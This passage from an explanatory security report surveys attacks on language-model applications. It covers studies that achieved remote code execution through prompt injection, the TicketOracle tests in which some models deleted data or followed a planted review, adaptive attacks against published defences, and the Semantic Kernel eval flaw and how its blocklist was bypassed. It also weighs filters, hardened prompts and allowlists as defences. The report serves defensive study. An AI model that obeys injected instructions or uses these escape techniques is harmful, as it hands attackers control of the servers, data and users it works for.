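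The team tested each application in stages, starting with an ordinary question to see whether it worked at all. The next stage checked whether it really ran code, because a language model can invent plausible output for a program that never ran. The team asked for results that a model could hardly guess, such as the hash of a random string (a fixed-length code computed from the text). If the application got two of three such questions right, the team tried a simple system command. If that failed, they tried to get around the model's instructions or the restrictions on the Python code. The last stages checked whether the server could connect to an outside machine and whether it would open a reverse shell.

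| Result | Open source | Closed source | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunctioned | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Could not run code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Restricted the prompts users could enter | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Protected the execution of code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other reasons for failure | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Allowed SQL injection only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Allowed remote code execution | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 24 | 27 | 51 |

Of the 16 applications that allowed remote code execution, 14 also allowed a persistent remote shell, including the four that allowed root access. The team ran commands in seven of the 16 without trying to bypass any defence. In another seven, it had to use wording that overcame the model's instructions or its tendency to refuse, and in the other two it had to bypass restrictions on the code.

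Only two of the 34 attacks that failed did so because the developer had protected code execution, in both cases by running the Python in the user's browser instead of on the server. Most of the other failures are little evidence of security, since 13 applications crashed or malfunctioned and ten had no interpreter to attack.

### What the 31 per cent means

Sixteen of 51 is 31 per cent, but the share of all language-model applications that an outsider could take over is almost certainly lower. The team looked for applications that were likely to be vulnerable, and chose the 24 open-source ones because they used a function with a known flaw. A random sample would include many chatbots with no tools at all.

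The 31 per cent success rate is probably too low for applications that do run code. Twenty of the 51 applications passed the test for real code execution. If those 20 included all 16 that the team attacked successfully, as the order of the tests implies, the success rate was 80 per cent among applications that showed signs of running code. Twenty is a small sample, and the applications were chosen for their likely weakness, but 80 per cent is the more relevant figure for a developer with an interpreter behind a text box.

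Liu and colleagues report that they exploited 58.3 per cent of the open-source applications (14 of 24, counting the SQL injection) and 11.1 per cent of the closed ones (3 of 27). They attribute the gap to their access to the open-source code, which let them see whether a flaw existed and how to reach it.

Some of the gap comes from how the team built the sample. A closed-source application only had to match a word like "csv" to be included, and nine of the 27 did not run code. Leaving out the applications that malfunctioned or could not run code, the team exploited 14 of 16 open-source applications and 3 of 12 closed ones. The gap is still wide, so access to the code may well have helped. The closed products may also have had better protection, as both applications that ran code in the browser were in that group. Either way, 11.1 per cent is the share that outsiders broke into without the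 source code, and some of the rest may have been vulnerable to a more patient attacker. Even so, all three closed applications that the team exploited allowed a remote shell, and two gave root access.

These results describe frameworks and applications from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since fixed many of the flaws. Eight of the 11 framework teams responded within a day or two, although their patches often took much longer. Some application developers put protections in place within two hours, but seven reports had received no answer when the paper appeared.

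### Later measurements

AgentFuzz, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, instead uses fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs to find one that triggers a fault. Random characters are of little use against an assistant that expects English, so AgentFuzz has a language model write the first prompts, based on the names of the functions that lead to a sink. It runs the assistant on these prompts, measures how close each one came to the sink, and rewrites the most promising ones. It reports a flaw only when its test text reaches the sink.

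The team picked 20 popular open-source assistants that offered a web service and ran them on their own machines with OpenAI's GPT-4o. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the assistants, and the team confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit every one. For 14 of the vulnerabilities, they had to get around the model's instructions or refusals, and for five they had to escape restrictions on the code. The flaws had received 23 CVEs according to the paper's abstract, but 27 according to a later passage.

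One of the assistants, which the team doesn't name, had three tools: a document search, a web search, and a document search with permission checks. None was a code interpreter, but when the argument to the permission-checking search contained a certain phrase, the tool passed part of that argument to `eval`, a Python built-in that evaluates text as code. As with Semantic Kernel's download helper, the danger wasn't apparent from the tool's name.

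AgentFuzz examined 828 places where the 20 assistants called a dangerous function, and most of these calls did not yield a vulnerability. The team reviewed 83 of the calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged. A user could not influence what reached the function in about 94 per cent of them, and the developer had added a strict check in about another 5 per cent. One was a real flaw, which AgentFuzz had missed because the attack needed two messages in the same conversation. At that rate there would be around ten more among the unflagged calls, though one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

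The team also ran LLMSmith on the same 20 assistants. It found ten of the 35 vulnerabilities that the two tools found between them, and raised 332 false alarms. The earlier count of 20 flaws in frameworks is more likely to be too low than too high. People had checked those flaws by hand, which should have removed false alarms, but LLMSmith may have overlooked others, partly because it searched for only three dangerous functions.

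Both studies concentrated on one message that leads to one dangerous call. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looked at tools that are harmful only in combination. For example, a user asks an assistant to find a patch for a bug, and the assistant searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they run a stranger's code. *ChainFuzzer* tested 20 popular open-source applications with 998 tools in total and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of them. Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 302 needed more than one tool. The total is hard to compare with AgentFuzz's 34, because a method that works through chains of tools may count several routes to the same dangerous function.

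Collections of published flaws give some idea of what goes wrong but not how many applications are affected. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities in and around language-model software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examines security advisories on GitHub and finds that the most common weaknesses, code or command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, are old ones. In 37 per cent of the advisories, several problems occurred together, including manipulated prompts, poor handling of the model's output and excessive power to act.

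The broadest survey is *TaintP2X*, which He, Wang and colleagues presented in April 2026. They collected 41,266 GitHub projects that both connected to a language model and called a dangerous function, and kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars. Their program traces paths through the source code from the model's output to dangerous functions. A language model then discards paths where users can't influence the prompt or the code makes the output safe. They reported 101 remaining paths in 75 projects, and 74 of the paths led to code or command injection.

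The seventy-five projects make up 1.6 per cent of those surveyed, compared with 70 per cent in the AgentFuzz study and 95 per cent in ChainFuzzer's. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of projects. Many programs call a model in one place and run a system command in another, with no connection between the two. The other studies covered popular assistants built to act on a user's instructions. The survey's method also misses some flaws; in a trial, it detected 27 of 35 known ones.

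The program also raises false alarms. Among the cases it flagged in the same projects, He and colleagues judged 78 to be real and 36 to be mistakes. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 101 paths they report elsewhere. They sent 40 reports to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by the time of publication. They held back others because the flaw had little impact, was in demonstration code, or was already covered by a published warning.

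## The view that the message or the model should be the barrier

The developer of the sales page could try to stop an attack before it reaches the interpreter, leaving the interpreter and its rights unchanged. The developer would check the model's input, or choose a model that refuses hostile requests and instruct it to do so.

This approach is easy to adopt because a developer can add a filter between the text box and the prompt template without rewriting any tools or moving the interpreter. The teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit added a filter when they learned of the attack on their page. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke a dozen published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but they still grant that filters are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

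Filtering messages also keeps the assistant useful. Sales staff ask questions that nobody predicted, and a general interpreter can answer most of them. A perfect filter would block only hostile questions, unlike a restriction on the tool, which also blocks some legitimate ones. A filter can also log the messages it refuses, with the account name and time, which may alert the operator to an attacker who hasn't succeeded yet.

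Models have also become much harder to mislead. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, its employee Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). If a model refuses nearly every hostile request, a developer can get most of the protection by changing the model's name in a settings file.

### Forms with fixed choices

The sales page could replace its text box with menus for the region, the month and the type of figure. The server would insert the employee's selections into a question the developer wrote in advance. The server would have to reject any value that isn't on a menu, because people can send it requests without using the page. With that check, an attacker can't type an instruction that the model will read.

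Developers may call both this form and a filter "input validation", but the form is an allowlist, so it doesn't have to detect attacks. A filter leaves the text box open and has to check every message for attacks.

But the form can answer only the questions the developer foresaw. With three menus, the developer could write the calculations by hand and would need neither the model nor the interpreter. Most developers who put a model behind a page do so because they want to accept free text, which may be why only three of the 51 applications in the LLMSmith tests stopped the attack by restricting prompts. Menus also don't protect against instructions that a customer has planted in the orders table.

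### Filters that judge free text

*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) lists several kinds of filter, each with its own balance of safety, usefulness and speed. A word list is fast but misses paraphrases. A trained classifier is usually a small language model trained on harmless messages and known injections. It scores each message, and the application refuses those above a threshold. A developer can instead have a second large model judge the message, but this takes longer, and the second model also processes the hostile text. Some systems run a filter that needs little compute on every message and send only the doubtful ones to a filter that needs more.

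Wherever the developer sets the threshold, the filter will block some harmless messages and miss some hostile ones. Suppose a page receives 10,000 messages a day, of which ten are hostile. A filter that flags 1 per cent of the harmless messages will refuse about 100 legitimate questions a day to catch at most ten attacks. Staff will complain, and the operator will be tempted to loosen the filter.

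Context makes the judgement harder. A request to list the files in a folder is routine on a page for system administrators but an attack when sent through the sales page. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections didn't look harmful, so a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging many more ordinary messages.

*BASIS* (2026) tries to reduce needless refusals by distinguishing whether a text contains an injection from whether that injection would work on the model in use. An article about computer security, for example, may quote an injection without steering the model. BASIS predicts both before the model writes its answer, using the model's attention weights. These determine how much each part of the prompt influences the others. A developer who rents a model from another company normally can't see them.

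### Hardened prompts and ranked instructions

A hardened system prompt adds rules to the developer's instructions, such as to answer only questions about orders and refuse everything else. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines such prompts with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the rest. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model has stopped following it. These additions take almost no effort, but the model receives them in the same sequence as the attack.

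Laboratories go further and train models to rank instructions by source. The software that calls a model labels each message with a role, such as system, user or tool. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's published ranking, in which system and developer instructions outrank the user's and tool results carry no authority by default. Anthropic has a similar but less strict ranking. Training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. This learned tendency applies in every application that uses the model, but no separate program enforces it. It also depends on correct labels, and the paper shows that the software around a model can relabel untrusted text as a higher-ranking instruction, for example when one assistant delegates a task to another.

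Ranking is most useful against an outsider who plants text in a document or a web page, since that text has the lowest rank. It is less useful against an employee who types a hostile request, because that request comes from the user. The model then has to follow the developer's rules over the user's wishes, or recognise the request as harmful and refuse it.

A model can be good at resisting prompt injection and worse at refusing malicious requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But when tested as a coding and computer-use agent, without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The developer of the sales page could therefore learn little from injection scores alone about the risk from a dishonest employee.

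### TicketOracle: one tool and seven models

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested how much depends on the model when the rest of the application stays the same. They built TicketOracle, a web application whose assistant answers questions about concerts. Its one tool has the server fetch a web address and returns the reply. An administrative service on the same machine can list and delete users. It accepts connections only from that machine, so outsiders can't reach it, but the assistant's tool can. The researchers deliberately wrote the tool without any check on the address.

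They tried five attacks. In four of them, the attacker typed a request into the chat:

- to find out whether a service was listening on a particular port (a numbered connection point) of the server;
- to read the private user records;
- to delete a user or an event, with the service confirming the deletion;
- to make the same kind of change through an address that returns an empty reply, which the researchers verified in a log.

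In the fifth, the attacker put an instruction in a concert review, and an innocent user later asked about the concert.

The application had a plain system prompt and a hardened one. The hardened prompt listed the permitted addresses and event names and told the model to refuse anything else. This list existed only in the prompt, and the code that fetched the pages didn't use it.

The researchers ran ten trials of each attack on each model in April 2026. The table shows how many succeeded. The table's four typed attacks used the plain prompt.

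| Model | Probe a port | Read user records | Delete data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review, plain prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
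| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain prompt, all 40 typed attacks succeeded against Llama and none against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Changing only the model stopped every attack in the set, which is good evidence for putting the barrier at the model. A developer who later switches to a cheaper model may therefore lose the protection without changing anything else.

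The models' refusals didn't match the amount of harm an attack would do. GPT-oss refused to reveal user records in all ten trials but deleted data in all ten. Gemini deleted data every time when the service confirmed the deletion and never made the change when the reply was empty, although the effect on the data was the same. Qwen and DeepSeek carried out nearly every typed attack but did not act on the planted review, while GPT-oss acted on the review half the time. A developer who tried only one of these attacks could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a model.

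The hardened prompt stopped the typed attacks on all seven models. The model itself has to read the prompt's list and apply it, so Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian can't be quite right when they write that the list catches forbidden addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them. They didn't try to improve their typed attacks against the models, so the result shows only that the hardened prompt stops simple attempts.

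They adapted the planted review to the hardened prompt, and Llama then followed it in all ten trials, up from six. Either the new review text or the hardened prompt could have caused the increase, though they suggest that the hardening made the attack stronger. In all ten trials, Llama fetched an address that its instructions told it to refuse.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The researchers ran all ten trials of an attack in one conversation, so the model could see its earlier responses. Claude's refusals became shorter as the conversation went on, sometimes to nearly a single word. A score of ten or zero may therefore reflect one decision the model kept repeating. For every attack except the one with the empty reply, the researchers also counted a success only if the model reported the result to the user, so a deletion the model carried out but didn't mention would have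 counted as a failure.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed set of attacks, and it may do well because it has learned what those attacks look like. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) points out that a real attacker can revise an injection until it works.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks came from automated methods and a competition with more than 500 people. Some of the defences are meant to stop users from getting forbidden information from a model, and the others are meant to stop prompt injection. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

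The main approaches all failed against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence they target. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1 per cent of a benchmark's standard attacks but more than 95 per cent of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Three of four filters missed more than 90 per cent of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth missed 71 per cent. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

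Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so these figures don't give the chance that an ordinary visitor to the sales page would succeed. In the tests of filters, their automated attacker also received the filter's confidence score, which a web page would not normally reveal.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On one small model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8 per cent. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The difference from the earlier results may come largely from how strong the attackers were, which is a reason to distrust any single score.

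Newer models are much better at resisting attacks, at least known ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a public competition now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then had teams of AI agents search for new attacks in 100 invented scenarios. An attack succeeded if it made the model call a tool unrelated to the user's task. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the target resisted in 87 scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts, but in only 66 when the attacker had the full 320.

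The other models did far worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in ten scenarios at the full budget, and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resisted in one each. The attacker's ability also mattered. The three weaker Gemini models never succeeded as attackers against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. A model that passes its tests today may therefore become easier to attack when attackers get better models.

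Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's filters and other outside defences, so their results describe the models alone. The unwanted tool calls were mostly harmless, and a model might refuse a request that looked dangerous. But on the sales page, a request to list files can look harmless too.

Defences enforced outside the model need such tests too. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* said it was still unknown whether these rules would withstand a strong adaptive attacker.

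### What a 99 per cent success rate means

Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of hostile messages and an attacker sends 100 of them. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that the filter stops them all is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If a filter stops 99 per cent of malicious messages and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The chance reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts. A filter that stops 99.9 per cent would reduce the chance over 100 attempts to about 10 per cent, but over 1,000 attempts it would again be about 63 per cent. These are the chances of getting past the filter, and a message that does so must still persuade the model before the attack can succeed.

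Real attempts are not independent. If the attacker sends the same message again, most filters will return the same result, and slightly different versions will also tend to fail together. But an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next. An operator who notices 20 refused messages from one account can close that account.

Published results for Anthropic's models show how far off the simple calculation can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on a later benchmark. The fourth column below applies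 the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The attackers did worse than the formula predicts in every row. A likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. If half the scenarios in a test were impossible to attack and attempts succeeded 9.4 per cent of the time in the other half, the average for one attempt would still be 4.7 per cent. But the attacker could not succeed in more than half the scenarios, however many attempts they made.

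The results for Gemini 4 Argon show the opposite. The attacker succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320, compared with about 26 if it had continued at the same rate. One would expect this from agents that share notes and learn from failures, though 100 scenarios are too few to be sure.

Opus 4.6 resisted all 50 attacks in TicketOracle under the plain prompt, but its row in the table shows that a more persistent attacker in a different setting usually got through by the 200th attempt. Yet VentureBeat also reports that no attack on it succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A model doesn't have a single level of resistance that a developer can look up and apply to a new application.

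### One layer among several

People who build these defences rarely claim that one of them is enough. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the model alone. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI shares David C's doubt that anyone will fully solve the problem. Defenders argue that a filter, a hardened prompt and a well-trained model each stop some of the attacks that the others miss. If a filter misses 1 per cent of attacks and the model obeys 5 per cent of those, one attack in 2,000 succeeds.

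That calculation again assumes independence, this time between the layers. A message may get past both the filter and the model because it looks ordinary, and an attacker can search for wording that gets past both, so the benefit of combining them has to be measured.

The measurements are encouraging but uneven. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. According to VentureBeat, they reduced the rate for single attempts on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03 to 2.09 per cent. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports the best result, for Opus 5 in a web browser, where 3.70 per cent of attacks succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with them. If those scenarios were a random sample, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of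 up to about 2.3 per cent.

The safeguards in the Opus 5 test included one check on what the model reads and another on risky actions before they run. The action check probably adds more than another message filter would, because it examines what the model is about to do. A tool call has to name a file or an address, even when the message that led to it is vague about its purpose. If the tool is an interpreter, however, the check has to judge an entire program, and the check may itself be a model that an attacker can mislead.

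A filter's log can also identify an employee who keeps trying to get at the server's files, but if a customer planted the instruction in a delivery note, the log will show only an innocent employee asking about orders. The log is most likely to omit the messages the filter failed to recognise, so the operator needs to log the tool calls as well.

The defenders are right that these layers are worth having, because they reduce the number of attacks that succeed. For an assistant that can only search public documents, a rare failure may be acceptable. But on the sales page, a single failure gives the attacker an interpreter with access to the server's files and passwords. A second filter would make that failure rarer but would not limit what the attacker could take.

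## The view that these are ordinary software flaws to be repaired in the tool

A developer can also leave the model as it is and change the code that receives its output. In their account of the two Semantic Kernel flaws, Microsoft's researchers argue that the model works as designed when it turns language into arguments for tools, and that the fault lies in frameworks and tools that use those arguments unchecked. On this view, developers should treat any parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

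The claim that the model works as designed is a little generous. When a planted review makes an assistant act against its user, the model has failed at something its makers train it to do. But Microsoft's rule doesn't depend on that claim, because a tool that rejects malformed arguments will reject them whether an attacker steered the model or the model made a mistake.

A repair in code also behaves the same way every time, so a developer can test it. Microsoft could name the release that closed each flaw, whereas nobody can name a release that guarantees a model will refuse. Microsoft told developers that they only had to upgrade, not redesign their assistants.

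### Old flaws with a model in the path

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, who built TicketOracle, extend this position to web applications in general. They call the pattern LLM2X, where X stands for a known type of web flaw. In their analysis, the flaw usually already exists in another component. The model turns the attacker's words into a query, an address or a piece of web code and passes it to that component.

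They describe eight types, five documented in earlier research or public reports and three they constructed by analogy. The table adds the usual repair for each.

| Type of flaw | What reaches the unsafe component | What goes wrong there | Usual repair | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A database query | The database runs it without restriction | Permit only certain tables and operations | Documented |
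| Cross-site scripting | Text that contains web code | The user's browser runs the code | Encode the text so that the browser only displays it | Documented |
| Template injection | Text that contains template commands | The program that fills in page templates carries them out | Insert the text into a fixed template as data | Documented |
| Command injection | Part of a system command | The tool pastes it into a command line | Pass it to a fixed program as a separate value | Documented |
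| Insecure direct object reference | A record number | The lookup ignores who is asking | Search only the user's own records | Documented |
| Cross-site request forgery | A forged request to the assistant's memory | The memory service accepts it as the user's own | Check where the request came from and require a secret token | Constructed |
| XML external entity injection | A document in XML, a structured text format | The program that reads it opens files the document names | Turn off such references | Constructed |
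| Server-side request forgery | A web address | The server fetches any address | Build the address from a checked identifier | Constructed |

The evidence for the last row is stronger than the word "constructed" implies, because NVIDIA's team had already exploited that flaw in one of LangChain's early chains.

In some of these cases, the model's behavior hardly matters. One public chatbot looked up orders by number. The numbers followed a predictable pattern and the lookup code never checked who owned an order, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and delivery details. A more obedient or more suspicious model would have changed little, because the chatbot was meant to answer questions about orders. In the forgery case, the attacker's web page uses the victim's browser to write a false fact into the assistant's memory. The model processes no hostile prompt at that moment,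 and the harm appears only when it retrieves the false fact in a later conversation.

An attack by the security company Quarkslab shows how much access such flaws can give someone who starts with an ordinary account. A client had hired the company to attack its live system, and Quarkslab later published the method, using a mock medical assistant to demonstrate it. A chat message made the model include a script in its answer, and the page ran the script instead of displaying it as text. The script could read the token that kept a user logged in because the developers had left out the usual protections.

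At that point the attackers could steal only their own token. But each conversation had a predictable web address, and the server showed the conversation to any logged-in user, even though the page had no share button. An administrator who opened the attackers' link would give the attackers an administrator's session, and with it control of the whole platform. Quarkslab's most important recommendation was to validate and encode everything the model returns before the page displays it.

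The model did almost nothing in AutoJack, and Microsoft (2026) similarly concluded that any service that starts or directs other programs must authenticate its callers, even those on the same computer.

### What the comparison with SQL injection gets right

Supporters of this view often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, which developers know how to prevent. Suppose the sales page has a fixed query that finds orders from one region. With a parameterised query, the developer writes the query with a placeholder where the region belongs:

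`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE region = ?`

The database parses the query's text and fixes its structure before it receives the region as a separate value. If someone supplies a fragment of SQL as the region, the database therefore looks for a region with that name and finds none.

Parameterised queries work equally well when a language model supplies only a value, such as the region. But many assistants let the model write the entire query, and then an attacker can influence its structure. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that parameterised queries aren't enough in that case.

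In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested a job-listing site they had built with a LangChain chatbot that wrote its own SQL, ran it and explained the result. The chatbot's database connection could read and change every table. With LangChain's standard prompt and GPT-3.5, plain requests to delete a table, change another person's phone number or list all users succeeded in all 30 runs.

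The team then added rules to the prompt against changing data or reading other people's records. They got past both rules in every run. They also planted text in a job posting, so that an innocent user's question triggered the attack. One posting made the chatbot give a false answer every time on LangChain's simpler component, which runs one query per question, and 60 per cent of the time on the component that can run several. Another posting made the chatbot change a user's email address while it answered a question about job descriptions.

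On the five models that could run both components reliably, the attacks on the restricted prompts generally worked too, though the team couldn't fully reproduce the email attack on three of them. GPT-4 resisted best and needed more elaborate prompts. These models are now old, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had no success with similar techniques on the newer models in their own study, although they didn't try to improve the prompts.

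Pedro and colleagues' defences have aged better because most of them don't depend on the model. They gave the chatbot a separate read-only database connection, so it couldn't delete or change anything. To protect private records, they wrote a program that rewrites the model's query before the database runs it. The program replaces any reference to the users table with a query that selects only the current user's row. A request for everyone's email address then returns only the user's own.

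They tested the defences on a bookshop application with an added chatbot. Together, read-only access and query rewriting stopped every attack but one of the seven, the planted posting that produced a false answer. In that attack, both the chatbot's query and the row it returned were legitimate, so a check on the query had nothing to reject. To catch it, the team used another model to inspect the query's results, but acknowledged that an attacker might mislead that model too.

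A tool can therefore accept queries the developer never foresaw and still enforce limits on them. But the program that rewrites those queries must recognise every way of naming a protected table, and Pedro and colleagues left ensuring this to future work.

### A hotel search that ran Python

CVE-2026-26030, the second Semantic Kernel flaw, involves the same mistake in a tool that needed no query language. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated it with an assistant they built to find hotels. If a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a function named `search_hotels` with "Paris" as the city. The function discards hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by how closely their descriptions match the request.

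To discard the other hotels, Semantic Kernel wrote a small piece of Python around the city's name:

`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

A lambda is a short function without a name, and this one checks whether a hotel's city is Paris. The framework passed the text to `eval`, which ran it as code. Only quotation marks separated the city's name from the rest of the program. If the model supplied a value containing a quotation mark, the name would end early and Python would treat the rest as code. Carelessly written SQL queries fail in the same way.

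A single prompt opened the calculator program on the computer running the assistant. The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the model's input and the assistant had a search tool that used the framework's In-Memory Vector Store with its default settings. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) describes the flaw as one would describe any other bug that lets an outsider run code, without mentioning prompts or language models.

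### Why the blocklist failed

The framework's developers had foreseen the danger and added a check before `eval`. The check parsed the filter into a syntax tree, a structured breakdown of the code. It rejected anything other than a lambda and searched the tree for names listed as dangerous. The filter then ran without Python's built-in functions, which was meant to limit what harmful code could do if it passed the check.

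All of these measures failed against the researchers' attack:

- The list omitted several names that the attack used.
- The hostile code sat inside a valid lambda, so the test of the filter's overall form accepted it.
- Removing the built-in functions didn't remove everything else in the running program. Even a simple Python value has links to other objects, and code can follow them until it reaches a function that runs system commands.

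The check also ignored one of the ways Python code can refer to an object's parts. The researchers didn't need this gap, but it would have let an attacker use names that were on the list.

Adding the missing names to the blocklist would have stopped this attack. But Python has many ways to reach the same function, and a blocklist's author has to anticipate all of them. An allowlist avoids this problem because its author only has to describe what a legitimate filter looks like.

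Microsoft's repair has four parts, and three of them are allowlists:

- **Permitted syntax.** A filter may contain only certain constructs, such as comparisons, arithmetic, fixed values and logical operators like "and".
- **Permitted calls.** A filter may call only functions from a list of safe ones.
- **Barred attributes.** A filter may not read the attributes that lead from an ordinary value into Python's internal structure. This part is still a blocklist.
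- **Restricted names.** The only name a filter may use on its own is that of its parameter, `x` in the example. It can't refer to any other object in the program.

The filter for Paris passes because it compares one of the hotel's fields with a fixed value. An attack fails if it uses any construct, function or name outside the allowlists, even one that the developers never thought of. Filters must read fields such as `city`. The names of these fields differ between applications, which may be why Microsoft kept a blocklist for attributes.

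That remaining blocklist seems to matter. According to NewReleases, a site that republishes release notes, version 1.39.2 "inversed the filter logic" for these stores, which may refer to the change from a blocklist to an allowlist. But MITRE lists every version before 1.39.4 as vulnerable, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links the final patch to the barred attributes. If the allowlist arrived in 1.39.2, it probably wasn't enough without the attribute blocklist. The developers changed the filter again in March 2026, according to a copy of the project's change log on Morph.

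A simpler repair for the hotel search alone is to have ordinary code compare each hotel's city with the value the model supplied, without turning that value into program text. This is equivalent to a parameterised query and needs no list. Microsoft's validator makes sense for a framework whose developers want to write more complicated filters, but an application that only needs to match a city can avoid `eval`.

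Upgrading doesn't reveal whether someone used the flaw earlier. Microsoft advises operators to search the records from when the vulnerable version was running, for example for command-line programs that the assistant's process started. If they find any, they should replace the passwords and keys that the assistant could reach.

### PandasAI and LangChain

PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables, had to restrict full Python programs, which is much harder than restricting a filter. It limited the keywords and functions that the model's code could use and the environment in which the code ran. Liu and colleagues say its developers were more aware of security than most, but they still escaped the restrictions using standard features of Python. They found two ways to run arbitrary code and one to read and write files.

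Their attacks also had to get past PandasAI's long prompt template, which tended to draw the model's attention away from a short hostile request. The developers had written the template to describe the table, so this protection was accidental. In February 2025, CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* reported that an attacker could again run code through the chat prompt. SinaptikAI, which makes the library, responded with additional security settings.

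The developers of LlamaIndex, another framework, also fixed a flaw in a tool for querying tables, but Liu and colleagues got around the fix through a third-party library. Of the 20 vulnerabilities they found across all frameworks, eight involved a restriction or fix that failed. In another 11, the framework ran the code without any check.

LangChain mostly responded by moving the risky components out of its core library and adding the `allow_dangerous_code` setting, rather than by filtering the code. A developer who turns on the setting gets the same interpreter as before. This approach at least makes clear what the tool does, whereas a filter that fails may lead developers to believe they are safe.

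### Choosing from a list of functions

Some developers can remove the interpreter. In 2025, after assessing dozens of AI applications, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which had broken `llm_math`, published advice against running a model's output with `exec` or `eval`, even where a library hides the call behind several layers and adds safeguards. The team recommends that the application instead identify the intended action in the model's reply and match it to one of a fixed set of permitted functions.

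On the sales page, the developer might write functions for totals, averages and counts. When an employee asks for the average order value in March, the model would return three short items: "average", "order value" and "March". The server would check each against a list and then call the developer's own function. It could not carry out an instruction to read the password file, because no function on the list opens files.

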